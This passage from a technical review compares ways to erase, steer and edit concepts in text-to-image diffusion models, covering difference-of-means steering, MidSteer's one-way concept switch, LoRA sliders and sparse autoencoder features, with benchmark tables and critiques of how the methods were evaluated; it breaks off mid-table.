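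Narrow testing seems the more likely explanation for at least the strongest claims. Older methods also looked nearly perfect when they were tested on only a concept's own name and a few distant subjects, and their failures appeared once people tried kittens, red cars and blue couches. A new method may well be better, but a result on Snoopy and legislators can't show that it avoids the trade-off. Showing that would require running old and new methods at several strengths on the same generator, then plotting how often the erased concept's other names and subtypes still work against how well the generator preserves its closest neighbours. The new method should preserve those neighbours better at every level of removal, including the strongest.

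Papers have started to report effects on related and unrelated concepts separately. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (November 2026) defines preservation separately for each group and compares both with the unedited model, so an average over many intact unrelated concepts can't hide damage to a related one.

For an owner choosing a method now, the purpose matters more than the overall score. UCE or ESD-x is a sensible first choice for stopping people from using a living painter's name, because most users will type that name and damage to other painters' styles would be hard to justify. For content that must not appear under any wording, the evidence supports using stronger methods and accepting some damage, but none of the methods tested here is reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

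## Does a steering direction work across prompts, strengths and models?

The usual steering direction is a layer's average activation for prompts with a concept minus its average for matching prompts without it. Adding a multiple of this direction during generation should add the concept, and subtracting it should remove the concept. A direction computed from a few dozen prompts is useful only if it has the same effect on other prompts.

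The idea of a steering direction comes from GANs. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that separate directions for separate visual properties often emerged in the space of a GAN's short input vector without anyone training for them. Diffusion models have no such compact vector, but researchers found directions with similar effects among the activations of the denoising network. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) cites Kwon and colleagues (2023) as among the first to find them in diffusion U-Nets. It also describes a later method that learns one vector per concept and adds it at the U-Net's bottleneck.

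### Steering in cross-attention

CASteer applies the recipe to the outputs of the cross-attention layers:

1. Write pairs of prompts such as "A picture of a man, baroque style" and "A picture of a man". Gaintseva and colleagues used 50 pairs for a concrete concept such as Snoopy and 210 for an abstract one such as nudity.
2. Generate an image from each prompt and record the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step. Average the outputs over image patches and prompts.
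3. For each layer and step, subtract the average without the concept from the average with it, and scale the result to length 1. Call it s.
4. When generating from a new prompt, replace each patch's output h with h − β(s·h)s.

The inner product s·h estimates how much of the concept a patch contains, so the correction is large where Snoopy is forming and small in the sky behind him. With β = 1, the formula removes exactly the part of h along s. CASteer uses β = 2, which reverses that part. Optional clipping leaves a patch unchanged if its inner product is negative.

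On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the direction for nudity carried over well to prompts that don't name it. With 4,703 risky prompts, an automatic detector found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's images, compared with 182 after UCE, 121 after ESD-u, 12 with CASteer and 7 with clipping. With steering, FID on ordinary captions was slightly better than the original model's. Steering against Mickey also worked on the prompt "a mouse from Disneyland", though Gaintseva and colleagues show this only in example images.

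Broad categories were harder to suppress. The team averaged the directions for seven kinds of inappropriate content to suppress them all at once. The share of images that a classifier flagged fell from 48.9 to 25.6 per cent, barely below Receler's 27.0 per cent. Sexual content fell from 60.2 to 20.7 per cent, but hateful content fell only from 44.2 to 29.0 per cent. Perhaps hateful images have less in common visually, so no single direction covers them all.

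Results for painters' styles varied too. GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh's style in 95 per cent of the relevant images before steering and in 25 per cent after steering with clipping. For Kelly McKernan, a living artist, recognition fell from 80 to 5 per cent. Recognition of the other artists fell by nine percentage points when steering targeted Van Gogh's style and by two when it targeted McKernan's.

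CASteer relies on separate cross-attention layers, so anyone steering a single-stream transformer would have to choose other layers and test the method again.

### Turning horses into motorcycles

Replacing one concept with another is harder than removing one. Suppose the steering direction s points from motorcycles to horses. Reversing the component of h along s turns horses into motorcycles, but also motorcycles into horses.

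Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, set out to find a one-way switch. They consider affine changes, which multiply an activation X by a matrix A and add a constant vector b. Let Z₁ be 1 for prompts about horses and 0 for all others, and Z₂ the same for motorcycles. MidSteer minimises

E‖AX + b − X‖², subject to Cov(AX + b, Z₁) = Cov(X, Z₂)

Cov(X, Z₁) is proportional to the difference between the average horse activation and the average over all prompts. If horses and motorcycles are equally common in the data, the constraint therefore moves the average horse activation to where the average motorcycle activation was. MidSteer is guaranteed to do this with the affine map that changes activations least on average.

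The solution is easiest to read after centring the activations and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening. Write u for the covariance with horses and v for the covariance with motorcycles. Then

f(x) = x + β(v − u)(u·x) / |u|²

where β = 1 gives the full switch. This has the same form as the formula for TIME, the method that turned roses blue, with k set to zero. Every activation moves from horse towards motorcycle by an amount that depends on its inner product with "horse".

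In the invented example below, the first number is the amount of horse in an activation and the second is the amount of motorcycle. The cow's activation contains a little horse, and its other features don't change.

| Activation | Before | Reversal | MidSteer, β = 1 | MidSteer, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−2, 3) |
| Motorcycle | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
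| Cow | (0.3, 0) | (0, 0.3) | (0, 0.3) | (−0.6, 0.9) |

MidSteer does not change the motorcycle because its inner product with "horse" is zero. The constraint itself does not cover motorcycles, so a target that resembles the source could still change. The example also implies that high steering strength will distort the cow, because the cow's small horse component will become a large motorcycle component.

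Gaintseva and colleagues tested the switch on SDXL with 80 prompt templates, such as "a tattoo of a horse", and ten seeds for each. They compared MidSteer with CASteer and with LEACE-Switch, a two-way method that also corrects for how activations normally vary. The table gives CLIP scores. For reference, an ordinary picture of a horse scores 71 for "horse" and 49 for "motorcycle". A full switch corresponds to β = 2 for CASteer and LEACE-Switch but β = 1 for MidSteer.

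| Method | β | Horse prompts, score for "motorcycle" | Motorcycle prompts, score for "motorcycle" | Cow prompts, score for "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 49.1 | 70.7 | 72.7 |
| CASteer | 1.5 | 68.3 | 63.7 | 72.0 |
| CASteer | 2 | 69.5 | 52.9 | 70.9 |
| CASteer | 4 | 68.7 | 49.9 | 48.6 |
| LEACE-Switch | 1.5 | 68.6 | 67.0 | 72.2 |
| LEACE-Switch | 2 | 68.8 | 53.3 | 72.2 |
| LEACE-Switch | 4 | 68.0 | 49.6 | 64.6 |
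| MidSteer | 1 | 68.7 | 70.7 | 72.2 |
| MidSteer | 2 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 65.9 |

All three methods change the horses. CASteer also turns the motorcycles into horses. As β rises, the motorcycle prompts' score for "motorcycle" falls from 70.7 to 63.7 and then 52.9, while their score for "horse" rises from 51.8 to 68.3. LEACE-Switch fails in the same way, as expected of a two-way method. MidSteer preserves the motorcycles even at β = 5, where they score 70.4 for "motorcycle".

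The results for cows show that MidSteer's advantage over CASteer has two sources. At twice the strength of a full switch, cow images score about the same with LEACE-Switch and MidSteer, and far lower with CASteer. The correction that LEACE-Switch and MidSteer share seems to protect cows, while MidSteer's one-way constraint protects motorcycles. Neither protection is complete, and at β = 3 MidSteer's cow images score 51.0 for "cow" and 66.7 for "motorcycle". Pigs and dogs are almost unaffected at that strength, so a test on only those two animals would have missed the effect on cows.

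The comparison is somewhat unfair to CASteer because it uses the version without clipping. A motorcycle's activations should have a negative inner product with a direction that points towards horses, so clipping would leave them unchanged. That could fix the most visible failure in the table without new theory. MidSteer would still have one practical advantage, since an owner can build its change into the model's weights and generate images at the original speed. This isn't possible with clipping, because the correction depends on each patch.

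### How strong should the steering be?

MidSteer's guarantee covers average activations, not how strong the steering must be to change a picture. The related method LEACE, which is LEACE-Switch with β = 1, makes it impossible for a linear predictor to recover a concept from the activations. Yet in the SDXL test, this setting didn't make pictures from horse and motorcycle prompts look much alike. Horse prompts still scored 65.0 for "horse", and motorcycle prompts scored 71.2 for "motorcycle".

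One likely reason for this is that the methods change every cross-attention layer at once, whereas the theory treats one layer at a time. Another is that the rest of the network isn't linear, so it may use information that a linear predictor would miss. This may also be why CASteer needs to reverse a concept's direction to suppress the concept well, even though removing the direction should be enough.

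The strength that works also differs between pairs of concepts. MidSteer's β = 1 is enough for horses. When the same team changed Snoopy into Mickey, the score for "Snoopy" fell from 74.3 to 59.7 at β = 1 and to 54.5 at β = 2, so the standard setting left some of Snoopy behind. For a switch from violence to peace on SDXL, the standard setting did very little:

| MidSteer's β | Violence prompts, score for "violence" | Violence prompts, score for "peace" | Anger prompts, FID against unsteered images |
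|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 61.1 | 48.0 | – |
| 1 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 55.7 |
| 3 | 52.2 | 67.9 | 118.3 |
| 5 | 52.8 | 73.5 | 168.1 |

Raising the steering strength from 3 to 5 removes no more violence but changes the anger pictures much more. It also raises the score for "peace" to 73.5, whereas prompts for peace score only 54.9 without steering. The stronger steering seems to overshoot, perhaps towards stock symbols of peace that CLIP detects easily. On the diffusion transformer SANA, the score for "peace" never rose above 58.6.

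Users therefore have to choose the strength by looking at images. They should also check the most similar concepts and prompts that refer to the concept in other words. All 80 templates contain the concept's name, so the horse results don't show what happens to "a stallion" or "the winner of the Grand National".

### Sliders are small changes to the weights

A Concept Slider is a LoRA change to the weights that a user can turn up or down, for example to make a face older or a smile wider. For a weight matrix W, training finds two thin matrices B and A, and the generator then uses

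W + α · BA

where α is the position of the slider. Because B has only a few columns and A only a few rows, the file is small and can do only a limited range of things.

Steering and sliders are closer than this suggests. If CASteer uses the same s at every denoising step and no clipping, the owner can multiply it into the layer's last matrix, which becomes

(I − βssᵀ)W = W − βs(sᵀW)

The second term is also a product of two thin matrices, one with a single column and the other with a single row. The main difference is then that CASteer computes these matrices from averages, while a slider learns them through training.

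A Concept Slider also needs someone to name the attribute. SliderSpace searches for attributes automatically. For a prompt such as "picture of a monster", it generates about 5,000 images with different seeds and converts them to CLIP vectors. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the vectors vary most, and trains one slider for each. Finding 64 of them takes under two hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. A language model then suggests names for the sliders based on pairs of images.

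Gandikota and colleagues require each slider to have a consistent effect across seeds and prompt variations. The training objective rewards a change in the same CLIP direction for every seed, but it uses images from a single prompt, so consistency across prompts must be tested separately. In their user study, which did not measure consistency, people compared images made with random slider combinations to images from the underlying distilled model. They found the slider images more diverse in 72.4 per cent of comparisons and more useful in 66.0 per cent.

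### Moving sliders and directions between related models

Owners of distilled models would save work if they could reuse controls from the slower original. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) trained sliders on SDXL and added them, unchanged, to four distilled versions made by different methods. They did the same with two styles learned through customisation, which teaches a model new subjects or styles. The figures are percentage changes in CLIP score between the original image and the edited one, so a higher figure means a stronger effect.

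| Model using the control | Age | Smile | Muscular | Lego | Watercolour | Crayon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL (original) | 20.4 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 34.3 | 32.7 |
| Turbo | 19.0 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
| Lightning | 24.8 | 14.0 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 32.5 |
| LCM | 27.1 | 19.5 | 33.8 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 24.7 |
| DMD2 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 31.4 | 27.8 |

Every control still works on every version. Averaged over the six controls, the effect is 29.0 on SDXL and between 25.3 and 29.8 on the others. Individual controls vary more. The smile slider is more than twice as strong on Turbo as on Lightning, so a setting that gives a faint smile on one may give a grin on the other. A user can correct that by moving the slider. The scores don't measure whether the person in the picture is still recognisably the same, and a large change may be excessive, so the age slider's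 27.1 on LCM is not necessarily better than its 20.4 on SDXL.

Controls trained on distilled versions of SDXL also worked on SDXL itself. Gandikota and Bau show example images of this, though they left out LCM because they had trouble training controls on it. CASteer transfers from distilled models to save time. It computes one vector per layer from a single denoising step of SDXL-Turbo, then applies these vectors at every step of SDXL, and does the same with SANA-Sprint and SANA. CASteer reports that this works and shows pictures with Snoopy removed. Its detailed results for nudity and painters, however, come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has no Turbo version, so they don't test transfer.

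Cross-attention probably explains why a vector from a one-step model works at all the steps of a slower one. The keys and values depend on the prompt and not on the denoising step, so at every step the layer mixes the same values in different proportions. A direction that separates "Snoopy" from "no Snoopy" in that mixture may not change much from one step to the next.

The models in each of these pairs share an architecture and come from the same original model. Developers make a distilled model by adjusting the original's weights, so a direction in a given layer probably keeps roughly its old meaning. There is no such reason to expect a direction to mean the same thing in two separately trained models, even if their layers are the same size. The layers of SDXL and SANA don't match, so a slider for one can't simply be added to the other. Researchers applied MidSteer to both models and SliderSpace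 to SDXL and FLUX Schnell, but in each case they computed new directions or trained new sliders for the second model. These results support reusing the procedure on an unrelated model, but they don't show whether the directions themselves would transfer.

One could test whether a steering direction transfers between two unrelated models by learning a map between their activations on the same prompts, as Prakash and colleagues did for two closely related models. The mapped direction would have to work about as well as one computed directly in the second model. For most users, computing the direction directly is easier. MidSteer takes about a minute on one H100 graphics card to process 1,000 prompts for a new concept, plus a one-off calculation for each model, which took under 15 minutes on SANA.

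An intervention that works in one model may not work in a closely related one. In *Equal Dose, Different Coverage*, Liu (2026) asked the base and distilled versions of FLUX.2 klein to edit a picture by adding paint from an airbrush. Spraying one unit a second for nine seconds should leave the same spot as spraying nine units a second for one second, but the models painted spots of different sizes. Liu then took the vectors of the words that the two prompts share and shifted them towards their values in the other prompt. This moved the painted area towards the other prompt's result by 1.40 percentage points of the canvas in the distilled model, but by only 0.08 in the base model, which is indistinguishable from zero. The comparison is limited because the base model's spots differed less between prompts to begin with, the two models ran with different settings, and the test covered only eight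 layouts.

### Seeds and the number of steps

The averages in these tables can hide large differences between images. CASteer's score of 63.7 for motorcycles could mean that every picture is a strange hybrid, or that nearly half are horses and the rest are intact. A user who generates one picture would experience these failures very differently. Reporting how many images changed, over many seeds and at a fixed strength, would distinguish them.

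Consistency across seeds is easier to achieve in distilled models because their images vary less. Gandikota and Bau generated 100 images for each of five prompts and measured the average DreamSim distance between pairs. It was 0.337 for SDXL and 0.264 for a distilled version. For the prompt "person", it was 0.484 and 0.347. Testing a slider on 100 seeds of a distilled model therefore covers a narrower range of poses and compositions than testing it on the original, so a slider that works on the distilled model should be tested again on the original.

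Steering for fewer steps is another way to weaken an intervention. The evidence suggests that some steps matter far more than others, so halving the number of steps and doubling the strength may not give the same result. Gandikota and Bau worked out what finished image the model's prediction implied at each step. Distilled models had settled most of the composition after one step, while SDXL took about 30 per cent of its steps. Using SDXL for only the first of a distilled model's four steps raised the average distance between images from 0.264 to 0.350, slightly above SDXL's own. In Liu's experiment with Chinese prompts, shifting the word vectors during only the first two of four steps transferred 3.51 of the 3.98 percentage points that separated the two spots.

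Steering briefly in the early steps can therefore produce most of the desired change in composition or size. Doubling the strength later probably won't make up for missing those steps, and too much strength can affect neighbouring concepts, as it did with the cows in MidSteer. Removing a concept may require steering for longer, because the prompt continues to influence the image after the steering stops. If the prompt contains "Snoopy", later steps could restore some of his features. CASteer avoids this by steering at every step, so its results show the effect of strength but not how many steps a user could safely skip.

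## Do sparse features give more reliable control?

Steering with a difference of averages produces one direction at a time, and only for a concept that someone has named and written prompts for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions from a layer's activations without labels. If each direction stood for a single thing, such as "red" or "wood grain", a user could change one detail by strengthening one direction, and this might change less of the rest of the picture than a difference of averages would.

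### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE copies the activations of one layer by way of a long list of features, most of which must be zero. For the activation x at one image position, a common version computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The encoder matrix W_enc gives each of the m features a score, with b and c as learned offsets. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding the directions d_i of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score. Training reduces the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Other versions replace TopK with a penalty on the size of the scores (L1) or a learned threshold for each feature (JumpReLU).

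In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, the distilled version of SDXL. Their SAEs turn vectors of 1,280 numbers into 5,120 features, and the best ones keep 160 of these at each position. The list of directions, or dictionary, is longer than the vectors because SAEs are designed on the assumption that a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has dimensions, and uses only a few of them at once.

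To steer with feature i, one adds its direction to the activation at the chosen positions:

x′ = x + α · d_i

Adding the direction to the original x, instead of passing on the reconstruction x̂, preserves whatever the SAE failed to capture.

Researchers often judge an SAE by its explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that x̂ recovers. They also count dead features, which rarely activate and are therefore useless for control.

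### A feature can respond to a concept without producing it

People usually name a feature after the pictures in which it is most active. The encoder determines when a feature is active, but steering uses the decoder direction d_i, and training only requires the directions to add up to the right activation. A feature that is most active in pictures of limes might represent glossy green skin. It helps to represent a lime when combined with features for roundness and size, but adding its direction to a picture of a wooden table may only make the table green and shiny. Later layers may also ignore a direction that appears without the others that usually accompany it.

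Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, found a feature in the diffusion transformer SANA-Sprint that responds to nudity. On 118 new images, its AUROC was 0.980, meaning that a randomly chosen nude image scored higher than a randomly chosen non-nude one 98 per cent of the time. They chose the feature because it separated labelled images well, and they did not try steering with it. The feature looks like a good detector, but it is unknown whether suppressing it would keep nudity out of a picture.

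Xu and colleagues cite two results from language models that are reasons for caution. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that steering improved when they selected features by their effect on the output rather than by what activates them. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, prompting and other simple baselines steered models better than the SAE methods did.

### From one denoising step to many

Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs only on SDXL Turbo's one-step setting, using 1.5 million prompts. The SAEs decompose the updates (output minus input) of four of the 11 transformer blocks through which the prompt enters the U-Net.

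The SAEs still explained much of the variance when SDXL Turbo ran for four steps and when the original SDXL ran for 20, and the active features overlapped heavily from one step to the next. The SAEs can therefore still describe the activations, but the evidence that they can control SDXL consists mainly of example images. The intervention also had to change because SDXL uses guidance. Adding a feature to both the prediction with the prompt and the one without it weakened the feature's effect, presumably because much of the change cancelled out. Surkov and colleagues instead added the feature to the prediction with the prompt and subtracted it from the one without.

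For SDXL Turbo they built a benchmark, RIEBench, which tests whether features can carry part of one picture into another. One pair of prompts asks for a cute little pig and a cute little bunny, both with big eyes. The procedure is as follows:

1. Generate both pictures from the same noise, and use a segmentation model to outline the pig and the bunny.
2. Compute each feature's share of the total feature activity inside the two outlines. Rank the features by how much larger their share is in the pig.
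3. Generate the bunny again while subtracting some of its features and adding some of the pig's.
4. Measure how well the result matches the pig prompt, using the CLIP score, and how far it has moved from the original bunny, using LPIPS.

The pairs cover nine kinds of edit, such as changing an object, a colour or a background. Surkov and colleagues checked 50 pairs of each kind by eye and kept 296 of the 450. They discarded pairs in which a picture lacked the relevant content or the outline was wrong, so the results apply to things the generator already draws well.

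For eight of the nine kinds of edit, SAE features matched the new prompt better, for the same amount of change, than the network's individual neurons (51,200 per block) or copying the whole activation from one outline to the other. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often just moved to another part of the picture.

The SAEs were trained only on one-step activations and RIEBench used four steps, so this is good evidence that the features work over more steps. It is weaker evidence that they work on new prompts, because the method picks features for each pair using activations from a finished run of the desired picture. The result doesn't show that the features found for this pig would produce a pig with another prompt. Copying whole activations was also highly effective, and the SAE edits came closer to it as they transferred more features. The main advantage of sparse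 features is that they allow smaller, partial edits.

### Layout early, style in the middle

Even a feature that stays active throughout generation may not have the same effect at every step. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate SAEs for the start, middle and end of a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.4. To label the features, a vision pipeline outlined the objects in 40,000 generated pictures and gave a feature an object's name if the feature's active area overlapped the object with an IoU above 0.5.

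They could predict roughly where objects would appear from the features at the first step, when the model's estimate of the picture shows nothing recognisable (mean IoU about 0.26). To test whether they could change the layout, they tried to place each of ten objects, such as a bee or a book, in a chosen quarter of the picture by adding the object's features there and subtracting them elsewhere. In a second experiment, using 1,000 prompts, they added a feature across the whole picture for a cartoon look, beach scenery or painting.

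| Stage of the intervention | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit counted as successful | Change in the picture after the style edit (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Chance would put the object in the right quarter of the image 25 per cent of the time, so control over layout was nearly gone by the middle of generation. Early style edits mostly rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style, and late ones changed only fine texture.

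The layout result is the more convincing of the two. A style edit counted as successful if the picture's CLIP similarity to the style rose at all, and there was no comparison with an arbitrary feature, so it's unclear how impressive success rates of 69 and 78 per cent are. Even in the middle stage, average similarity rose only from 0.199 to 0.220. Tinaz and colleagues also chose the three style features from the middle stage, then matched them to features in the other two stages by comparing word labels, which may have favoured the middle stage. Edit strength also differed between stages. For layout it was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so timing may not explain the whole drop from 80 to 35 per cent.

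Tinaz and colleagues suspect that early control needed such high strength partly because the U-Net's skip connections carry information past the bottleneck, the block they edited. Surkov and colleagues similarly found that bottleneck features had little effect in SDXL Turbo.

These SAEs explained only 50 to 63 per cent of the variance in the bottleneck, but steering with them still moved objects reliably in the early stage, so an SAE doesn't need to reconstruct activations closely to be useful for steering.

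### Features in a large diffusion transformer

FLUX.1 Schnell, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters, has no skip connections of that kind, but its SAEs had a different problem. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that its first SAEs explained over 60 per cent of the variance, but more than 99 per cent of their features were dead. Most of the variation in the model's activations lies in a few dozen directions, so an SAE can greatly reduce its error by describing those and ignoring the rest. Whitening the activations, as in MidSteer, reduced the share of dead features to below 30 per cent.

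Shabalin and colleagues tested whether the features were understandable. They had a vision-language model look at the images that most activated a feature, describe what those images had in common, and then decide which other images fitted the description. SAE features did better than individual neurons on this test. The test may partly favour features for simple properties such as colour, and it does not measure steering.

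Steering worked only within narrow limits. A feature for anime style affected the prompt "A cartoon" but not a prompt like "A person", so a clear label doesn't guarantee that a feature will work. Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless it is related to what the earlier layers have started to generate. They steered for five of seven steps, because steering at all seven left visible artefacts. Subtracting features removed only small details and needed much more complex prompts. They give no success rates, so a user can't estimate from these observations how often a feature will work on a new prompt.

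### Finding the right feature among thousands

Researchers who label features one by one start with a feature and look for its concept, but a user who wants a red dress starts with the concept and has to find a suitable feature. SAeUron, a method from Cywiński and Deja (2025), does this search to remove unwanted concepts. It scores features by how much more active they are for the unwanted concept than for other concepts, then reverses the highest-scoring ones. It chooses how many to reverse, and how strongly, by generating and scoring test images for many combinations of the two settings.

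Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025) apply the SAE to the text encoder instead. Their Concept Steerers therefore change the input to the image network without changing the network itself. Shabalin and colleagues report that they performed as well as or better than other methods on SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1 Dev when tested with prompts designed to defeat the control.

*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) looks for one set of features that can both remove and insert a concept, using Surkov and colleagues' SAEs. It first outlines the concept in generated images. It then searches for the smallest set of features with which a simple classifier can tell the inside of the outline from the outside with at least 95 per cent of the accuracy it has with all features. A second classifier, which uses the original activations, determines how strong the edit should be. To remove a concept, ESSI uses the weakest edit after which this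 second classifier still recognises the concept in at most 5 per cent of the patches where it did before. The search needs no test images, and Baker estimates that it takes between 2,000 and 9,000 times less computation than some alternatives.

Baker reports decent scores for removing and inserting 20 objects, using one seed per prompt. But the calibration relies on the activations of one block, and Baker points out that later blocks or the prompt can bring the concept back. The best block also seems to depend on the task. ESSI worked best in the last block before the bottleneck, but RIEBench had rarely selected features from that block.

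### Searching with words and picture patches

D-Scope, the system that Xu and colleagues built, goes from a phrase to a single feature without labels. It relies on SigLIP 2, a model that, like CLIP, maps pictures and texts into one vector space:

1. Generate 10,000 pictures and record where each feature is most active in each of them. Keep the patches from the 64 pictures with the highest activity. A feature that is active in fewer than 64 pictures drops out of the search.
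2. Convert the patches into SigLIP 2 vectors and average them, giving more weight to patches with higher activity. The average v_i represents feature i.
3. Convert the request, such as "red dress", into a vector t, and pick the feature whose v_i is most similar to it.
4. Outline the dress in the original picture. Generate the picture again from the same prompt and noise, adding the feature's direction d_i inside the outline at every denoising step.

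In step 3, searching with "red dress" may retrieve a feature for dresses in general. A second version, contrastive retrieval, instead searches with the difference t("red dress") − t("dress"), which leaves mainly the redness.

Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. The SAEs covered five layers, the three versions of SAE (TopK, L1 and JumpReLU), and five ways of preparing the activations or starting the training. Each SAE has a dictionary of 18,432 directions.

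Good reconstruction was again a poor indicator of how many features were usable. One SAE in an early layer of Nitro explained 99.97 per cent of the variance, but only 1.5 per cent of its features, roughly 280, had been active in the latest stretch of training. Of 184 sampled features, only one had enough example pictures to represent it.

The steering tests used a middle layer, where the dictionaries had between 373 and 18,298 searchable features. The three dictionaries with the fewest features were always the three worst at steering. Among the rest, more features did not reliably help, and on Nitro the larger dictionaries tended to do worse. The best dictionary on SANA-Sprint was an L1 version that explained less variance than the TopK versions. Someone choosing an SAE for control would therefore have to test how well it steers.

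### What one retrieved feature achieved

The benchmark has 1,000 cases, made up of 100 changes, such as making a dress red, a chair metal or an umbrella open, each in ten contexts. In half the contexts the prompt doesn't specify the attribute, and in the other half it specifies a different one, such as a green dress. Xu and colleagues tested the two one-step models and SANA, the slower teacher model from which SANA-Sprint was distilled. For SANA, they reused SANA-Sprint's dictionaries instead of training new ones.

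The gain is the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity between the request and a crop around the object. LPIPS measures how much the rest of the picture changed. The simplest alternative in the benchmark is to type the new request into the prompt and generate again from the same noise. The benchmark also includes a dense direction computed separately for each case. Xu and colleagues generated the picture with the old prompt and with the new one, averaged the activations over the object in each, and took the difference. Each cell gives the gain, then the change outside the object, both multiplied by 1,000.

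| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro | SANA teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 37.9 / 393 | 36.4 / 290 | 39.3 / 421 |
| Dense direction | 38.8 / 147 | 29.0 / 60 | 34.8 / 219 |
| One feature, best dictionary | 33.4 / 166 | 22.6 / 54–55 | 30.0 / 242 |
| One feature, average of 15 dictionaries | 30.6 / 160 | 19.9 / 52 | 28.4 / 239 |
| The same without contrastive retrieval | 21.8 / 161 | 17.9 / 58 | 19.8 / 222 |

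The best dictionaries reached 86, 78 and 86 per cent of the dense direction's gain. The averages over all 15 dictionaries, 79, 69 and 82 per cent, are a fairer guide, since Xu and colleagues identified the best dictionary from its results on these same cases. Changes of state or shape were harder than changes of colour and texture, perhaps partly because the outline comes from the original picture. For example, an open umbrella has to extend beyond the outline of the closed one.

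Reusing the dictionary on the teacher worked well. The change outside the object was larger than on SANA-Sprint, probably because of steering the slower teacher model rather than borrowing the dictionary. The dense direction, which Xu and colleagues computed in the teacher itself, also disturbed the rest of the picture about one and a half times as much as it did on SANA-Sprint. The two models have a common origin, like the versions of SDXL that the sliders moved between, so the experiment doesn't show that the dictionary would work on an unrelated model.

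### How much of the gain would a user get?

Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths for every case and seed, and reported the one with the highest gain. A user could do something similar by generating ten pictures and keeping the best. Someone who sets the strength once and applies it to new prompts would get a smaller gain, and the benchmark doesn't show how much smaller. Picking the best of ten also inflates the gain from an ineffective feature. If the ten settings only changed the score at random, the highest gain would still usually be above zero, so a positive average gain is not surprising in itself.

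The strength also affects the rest of the picture. In one example, doubling it from 0.15 to 0.30 did not increase the gain but nearly doubled the change outside the dress. The procedure chose the strength by gain alone, so it may sometimes have caused a lot of extra disturbance for a tiny improvement. A better test would fix the strength on one set of cases, then measure both the gain and the change elsewhere in the picture on another set.

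This benchmark uses SigLIP 2 to find the feature, choose its strength and score the result. If SigLIP 2 wrongly matches some texture to "woollen", for example, it could retrieve a feature for that texture and then give a high score to the picture that contains it. A different model or human raters could check for this. The score also doesn't measure whether the dress is otherwise unchanged.

Some of the precision comes from the object's outline, which is drawn by a separate segmentation model, SAM 3. The direction is added only inside this outline, so the small change outside it is not evidence that the feature itself affects only dresses. The comparison with the dense direction, an ordinary difference of activations, is fair in this respect because both use the same outline and the same choice of strengths. On SANA-Sprint, the dense direction had a higher gain than all 15 dictionaries and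 disturbed the rest of the picture less than any of them did with contrastive retrieval. The same was true on the teacher. On Nitro, the sparse features disturbed the surroundings slightly less but had clearly smaller gains.

The dense direction has an advantage that a user may not want to rely on, because it requires generating the desired picture first. A more practical comparison would use a direction averaged over other prompts, like those of CASteer, which a user can compute in advance and reuse. The benchmark doesn't include such a direction, so it doesn't test whether a user with a list of common edits would be better off with an SAE.

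### Is prompting enough?

Typing the new request as a prompt produced a higher gain than any single feature on all three generators, even though prompting had one attempt per case and the features had ten. The best features reached 88 per cent of that gain on SANA-Sprint, 62 per cent on Nitro and 76 per cent on the teacher. Prompting is the better choice for a user who just wants a picture of a red dress.

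A new prompt is a poor choice for someone who wants to keep the rest of the picture. It changed the surroundings about 1.8 times as much as the average retrieved feature did on the SANA teacher, 2.5 times as much on SANA-Sprint and 5.5 times as much on Nitro. This is the strongest practical argument for steering in these results. But the feature was applied only inside the outline, while the new prompt acted on the whole picture. A further test could separate the effect of the feature from that of the outline by applying the new prompt only inside the outline too, for example by having the generator redraw just that area.

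### Testing with the wrong feature

The steering benchmark doesn't test random directions. A suitable control would add a random direction, or a randomly chosen feature, with the same outline and the same choice of ten strengths. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the gain would come from any change of the same size.

There is some indirect evidence that the gain depends on which feature is selected. Contrastive retrieval had a higher gain than direct retrieval for every dictionary on every generator, and the two differ only in which feature they select. On SANA-Sprint, the difference averaged 8.8 points out of 30.6, so at least that much of the gain depends on picking a good feature. On Nitro, it was only 2 points out of 19.9, so more of the gain could have little to do with the particular feature.

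A separate experiment on removing styles does include a control that uses the wrong feature. Xu and colleagues selected one feature for each of ten styles, such as mosaic or watercolour, and reversed it wherever it was strongly active. For the control, they applied the intervention meant for a different style. The table shows the dictionaries they selected for each generator and two others that removed more. All figures are percentages.

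| Generator and dictionary | Style no longer recognised | Same, using another style's feature | Other styles still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint, TopK (selected) | 53.8 | 3.5 | 96.4 |
| SANA-Sprint, L1 | 89.0 | 49.5 | 52.6 |
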